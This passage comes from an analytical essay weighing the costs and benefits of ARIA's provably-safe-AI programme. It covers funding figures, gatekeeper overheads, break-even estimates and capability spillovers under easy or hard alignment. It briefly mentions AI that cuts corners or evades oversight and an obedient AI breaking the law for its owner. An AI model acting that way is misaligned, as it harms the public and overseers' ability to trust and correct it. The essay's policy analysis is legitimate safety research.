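ARIA's programme is a useful example of the costs because ARIA has published the size of most of its funding calls. It offered up to £3.5 million for the first year of theory, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. Its 2025 call for tool builders offered £14.2 million for the proof database and the interfaces people use to work with it. ARIA put £3.4 million into the first phase of work on social questions. It had planned a single £18 million grant for machine learning, but cancelled that track and moved the money to tools, according to Ammann's thesis. The eight cybersecurity projects received £22 million, slightly more than the £20 million in the original call.

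| Item | Announced amount | Would an easy world still use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, first year | Up to £3.5m | Partly |
| Proof database and interfaces | £14.2m | Mostly |
| Money moved from machine learning to tools | £18m | Mostly |
| Social questions, first phase | £3.4m | Partly |
| Original applications (grid, supply chains, trials and others) | Not itemised on the programme page | Partly |
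| Cybersecurity | £22m | Yes |

The five amounts add up to £61.1 million, which is more than the whole budget, even without counting the original applications or later years of theory. Some of the figures are upper limits, and some may overlap. ARIA does not seem to have published accounts that reconcile them, so the table is a better guide to proportions than to exact spending.

Judging by their titles, the 22 theory projects differ widely in how much they depend on alignment being hard. Alexandra Silva's project is about automated reasoning for randomised distributed systems, in which many computers work together and make some choices at random. Engineers will want to verify such systems however well AI behaves. Vanessa Kosoy's project on learning-theoretic AI safety seems to depend much more on AI being hard to trust. Others, such as Filippo Bonchi's on "monoidal coalgebraic metrics",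 are close to pure mathematics and will probably have practical uses only if people adopt the modelling language they contribute to. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least seven of the 22 as closed by September 2026.

Some of the tools would also be useful however hard alignment turns out to be. ARIA asked for proof checking in several formats, including Lean, and for version control of models and specifications, both of which programmers could use anyway. It also asked for a way to verify claims about neural-network controllers, and for fast routines for category theory, the branch of mathematics behind its modelling language. Those last two are useful mainly if engineers start modelling physical systems in ARIA's way, which the critics doubt they will do.

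Some of the social research may matter more if alignment is easy. Cullen O'Keefe's team, one of the six ARIA funded, works on AI that follows the law, which matters because a perfectly obedient AI might break the law for its owner. Another team is studying how to verify an AI system without exposing private information, which would help the hospital and the pump supplier in the earlier example. The future of Markus Brill's project on combining people's safety preferences is less certain, because its most obvious use is setting risk limits for a gatekeeper.

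The original applications were supposed to show that the gatekeeper worked in a safety-critical field. ARIA funded nine teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). In the first phase, ARIA paid them largely to find out what customers needed, according to a notice on Find a Tender, the UK government's procurement site. A company could use that information to build ordinary software.

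ARIA's change of course made the programme depend much less on alignment being hard. Subtracting the announced money for theory, tools and social questions from the original £59 million budget leaves up to £37.9 million, or 64 per cent, for machine learning and applications, both of which served the gatekeeper. Tools and cybersecurity now account for 89 per cent of the announced funding.

If alignment were easy, the loss would depend on how much of each item people still used. If they used all of the cybersecurity work, three quarters of the tools, and half of the theory and social research, about £11.5 million of the £61.1 million would be wasted. If they used only 80 per cent of the cybersecurity work, 40 per cent of the tools, and 20 per cent of the rest, the waste would be about £29 million. These percentages are guesses, and even work that people use may be worth less than it cost.

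### Researchers, computers and the option to stop

The cybersecurity projects need fewer people than their budgets suggest. In its cybersecurity call, ARIA expects a typical team to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 on computing in each eight-week sprint. A project that runs for the full 15 months has time for eight sprints, so computing could account for £1.6 million of an award of £2.5 million to £3.5 million. Over those 15 months, eight teams of that size would use 20 to 40 person-years in total, compared with the six that ARIA says the verified compiler CompCert took.

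The loss to society depends on what these people would have done otherwise. Most of the mathematicians would presumably have done other mathematics, so the loss to more urgent work is small. The security engineers are harder to spare, because they could have spent those years using faster methods to fix exposed systems.

AI is reducing the human time that formal verification takes, but its effect on the total cost is much less clear. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, report that Google DeepMind's agents wrote over three million lines of proof for Signal's core cryptography. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) puts the total at over six million, and quotes the researchers as saying that the work took four weeks instead of the years an expert team has historically needed. But the company did not disclose the project's cost, according to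 UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*. Earlier verification work at Signal had also made the job faster, so the four weeks don't include all the work behind the result.

A funder can limit its losses by paying in stages. Before ARIA cancelled the machine-learning track, it offered grants for up to five teams, each with the equivalent of one or two full-time staff, to spend three and a half months writing proposals (ARIA, 2025). That is at most about three person-years of work, so ARIA could redirect the £18 million after losing very little.

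ARIA could also stop the tool builders' funding at a review after 12 months. If a team spends evenly over a 27-month contract, stopping at the review saves 56 per cent of the money. Across the £14.2 million, that would be about £8 million. So even a funder who thinks alignment will probably be easy could reasonably pay for the first year and wait for better evidence, as long as they are willing to stop.

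### Verifying one component or every action

A proof adds nothing to a program's running time, because it is checked before the program runs. Verified software can still be slower than unverified software if engineers had to simplify its design to make the proof possible, or if it spends time checking messages and keeping programs isolated from one another. The safety pilot reported that the HACMS helicopter handled as before, which is encouraging but does not measure how much computing power the software used.

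In the Oxford grid simulation, teaching the controllers to respect the network's voltage limits raised one day's running costs by about 6 per cent. Controllers that could earn a certificate might cost more to run. But the 6 per cent is the cost of following a safety rule, which a good operator would want to do even without a proof.

Replacing a learned system with explicit verified code could cost far more. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds calls this approach "uncompetitive" as a substitute for general AI, but he doesn't estimate the difference. A company avoids most of this loss if it keeps the learned system and verifies only the software around it, such as a firewall or the kernel that confines it.

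A gatekeeper for all AI action delays or blocks every action the AI attempts, whereas engineers need to verify a firewall only once, and again when they change it. The gatekeeper also blocks everything that nobody has managed to specify.

Suppose an AI does work worth £1 million a year to a company. The company can write specifications for 30 per cent of that work, and for that part the gatekeeper finds proofs for 90 per cent of the good actions. The company keeps £270,000 of the value and loses £730,000 a year, unless people do the blocked work instead. If the company uses the gatekeeper only for the machinery that the AI controls, which accounts for 5 per cent of the value, it loses £5,000 a year. A narrow gatekeeper may easily be worth that, because a mistake with machinery can injure someone even if the AI is aligned.

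A country could lose far more by requiring gatekeepers than by funding the research. Suppose AI would add £20 billion a year to the economy, and a law requiring a gatekeeper for every AI action delays half of that by one year. If the AI would have been safe without the gatekeeper, the country loses £10 billion, about 170 times the cost of ARIA's programme.

Counting all of this as a cost of the research would be unfair, since a government would still have to pass the law. But research can make such a law more likely by showing that a gatekeeper works. If it raises the chance of an unnecessary law by 1 percentage point, the expected loss is £100 million, which is more than ARIA is spending. ARIA has lowered this risk by giving up its aim of building consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. Its demonstrations might also bring benefits forward in the fields Ammann's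 thesis describes, where people now have to supervise AI at every step. A guarantee could do this if the AI was trustworthy but nobody could show it.

### A break-even calculation

ARIA is looking for applications whose benefits would reach "hundreds of millions of pounds per year in mature deployment", in the words of Ammann's thesis. That is a target, and the programme has not yet shown that it can meet it. For a rough calculation, assume that the benefit would be £300 million a year and that somebody would eventually achieve it without ARIA. Assume also that the programme has a 20 per cent chance of bringing it forward by one year:

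20% × 1 year × £300 million a year = £60 million.

This is almost exactly the programme's budget, so with these three assumed inputs the programme roughly breaks even. The answer changes a lot if any of them is wrong.

| Input changed | Low value | Expected benefit | High value | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (20%) | 5% | £15m | 50% | £150m |
| Time gained (1 year) | 3 months | £15m | 3 years | £180m |
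| Yearly benefit (£300m) | £100m | £20m | £1bn | £200m |

The expected benefit is £1.25 million if all three inputs take their low values and £1.5 billion if they all take their high values. The calculation therefore can't settle whether the programme is worth its cost, but it shows what a supporter has to believe about the inputs.

A year is probably too high an estimate for software, because AI companies and start-ups are already paying to verify widely used code. The programme may bring the benefit forward by only a few months. If the gain is three months and the chance of success is still 20 per cent, the yearly benefit has to be about £1.2 billion to cover the budget. Fewer others seem to be doing the same work for power grids and supply chains, so a year is more believable there. But the chance of success looks lower, since no project has yet published a certificate for a controller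 in a real industry.

Easy alignment also reduces the research's benefit in some applications. If operators have good reason to trust an AI that balances the grid, they may install it without waiting for a proof, so the research would speed up adoption less. Verified firewalls should keep more of their benefit, because there will still be attackers even if alignment is easy.

"Mature deployment" could easily be ten years away. At a discount rate of 3.5 per cent a year, a £60 million benefit in ten years is worth about £43 million today, so the programme would no longer break even. The calculation also leaves out what users would have to pay for installation and maintenance.

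ARIA's cybersecurity call gives a much larger figure, estimating that a robust solution would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year. It bases this on a worldwide cost of cyberattacks of several trillion pounds a year, 30 to 40 per cent of which it attributes to attacks that don't rely on deception or a compromised supplier. If a solution is worth that much, a one in 17,000 chance of bringing it forward by a year would cover the £59 million.

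Almost any project would pass that test, so it isn't very useful. The trillion is the value of solving the whole problem everywhere, and eight projects that verify particular components can't do that. The figure also relies partly on what ARIA calls a naive projection of an older estimate. A better estimate would start with the systems each team plans to protect, the attacks that proof would stop, and the number of operators likely to install the result.

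### What else the money could buy

A programme that breaks even can still be a poor choice if the same money would do more elsewhere. One comparison is the Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced in February 2026 that the fund had over £27 million and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects. If all the money went to those projects, the average grant would be about £450,000, and ARIA's £59 million would pay for about 130 more projects of that size.

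But those projects study how to make AI behave as intended, so they also lose much of their value if alignment is easy. The comparison matters more if alignment is moderately hard, because better oversight is then what is missing. Verified software would still reduce other dangers, but a funder worried mainly about AI that cuts corners should probably put more into oversight. A funder can also support both, as ARIA does. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists the agency among the Alignment Project's backers.

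If alignment is easy, the strongest alternatives to this research are other ways to reduce misuse and accidents. Suppose that spending £59 million on rewriting exposed software in memory-safe languages has a 40 per cent chance of bringing forward the same £300 million benefit by a year, for an expected benefit of £120 million. A funder who chose proofs instead would still expect to recover the budget, but would give up an additional £60 million of expected benefit.

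The 40 per cent is invented, but the ranking is plausible for ordinary office software, where the earlier estimate was that memory safety would stop most of the preventable breaches. It is less plausible for a verified kernel in a medical device. Large companies are already rewriting their code, so extra public money might add less to that work than to a neglected field. Funding decisions should depend on how much the next £1 million would add to each kind of work, and total benefits are a poor guide to that.

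### Whether helping AI capabilities is a cost

ARIA's tools could also help train stronger models, which Dalrymple called a "win-win" in ARIA's 2025 interview. Anyone can use the tools, because ARIA requires their builders to release software under two permissive licences so that many parties can check claims about AI systems. ARIA moved the £18 million to this open work from the machine-learning track, where it had demanded unusually strong governance and security because of the possible harm to others if the work was badly managed.

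Faster progress is a drawback if alignment is hard, because it leaves less time to find a solution. If alignment is easy, stronger models mostly do what people want, and better reasoning could produce useful software and science sooner. Suppose that each year AI adds £20 billion to an economy and its misuse does £5 billion of damage. Bringing both forward by a week yields about £385 million in benefits and £96 million in damage. The difference is several times ARIA's budget, but there would be a net loss if misuse did more damage than AI did good.

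The toolkit probably wouldn't speed up progress by even a week. AI companies already train models to write proofs in Lean, and Google DeepMind's agents verified Signal's cryptography in that language. ARIA's tools would have to offer something these companies couldn't quickly build themselves.

Misuse is the more serious concern if alignment is easy, because a tool that proves software correct can also find its flaws. The Google DeepMind team put two old bugs back into a copy of Signal's code, and its system proved that the altered versions were insecure. CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* reports that researchers used Harmonic's technology to find critical bugs in PHP, a programming language used for websites, and that the discovery set off a worldwide rush to install fixes. Whether such a discovery helps or harms depends largely on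 who makes it first and how quickly operators respond. Open tools give attackers, as well as small defenders, abilities that only large companies would otherwise have.

If alignment is moderately hard, capability gains are more likely to be harmful, because stronger models could arrive before the oversight needed to catch them taking shortcuts. ARIA could reduce that risk by publishing its proof checkers and specifications while sharing the tasks most useful for training models only with selected groups. Outsiders could still check proofs, but small defenders might have to depend on an AI company to find them.
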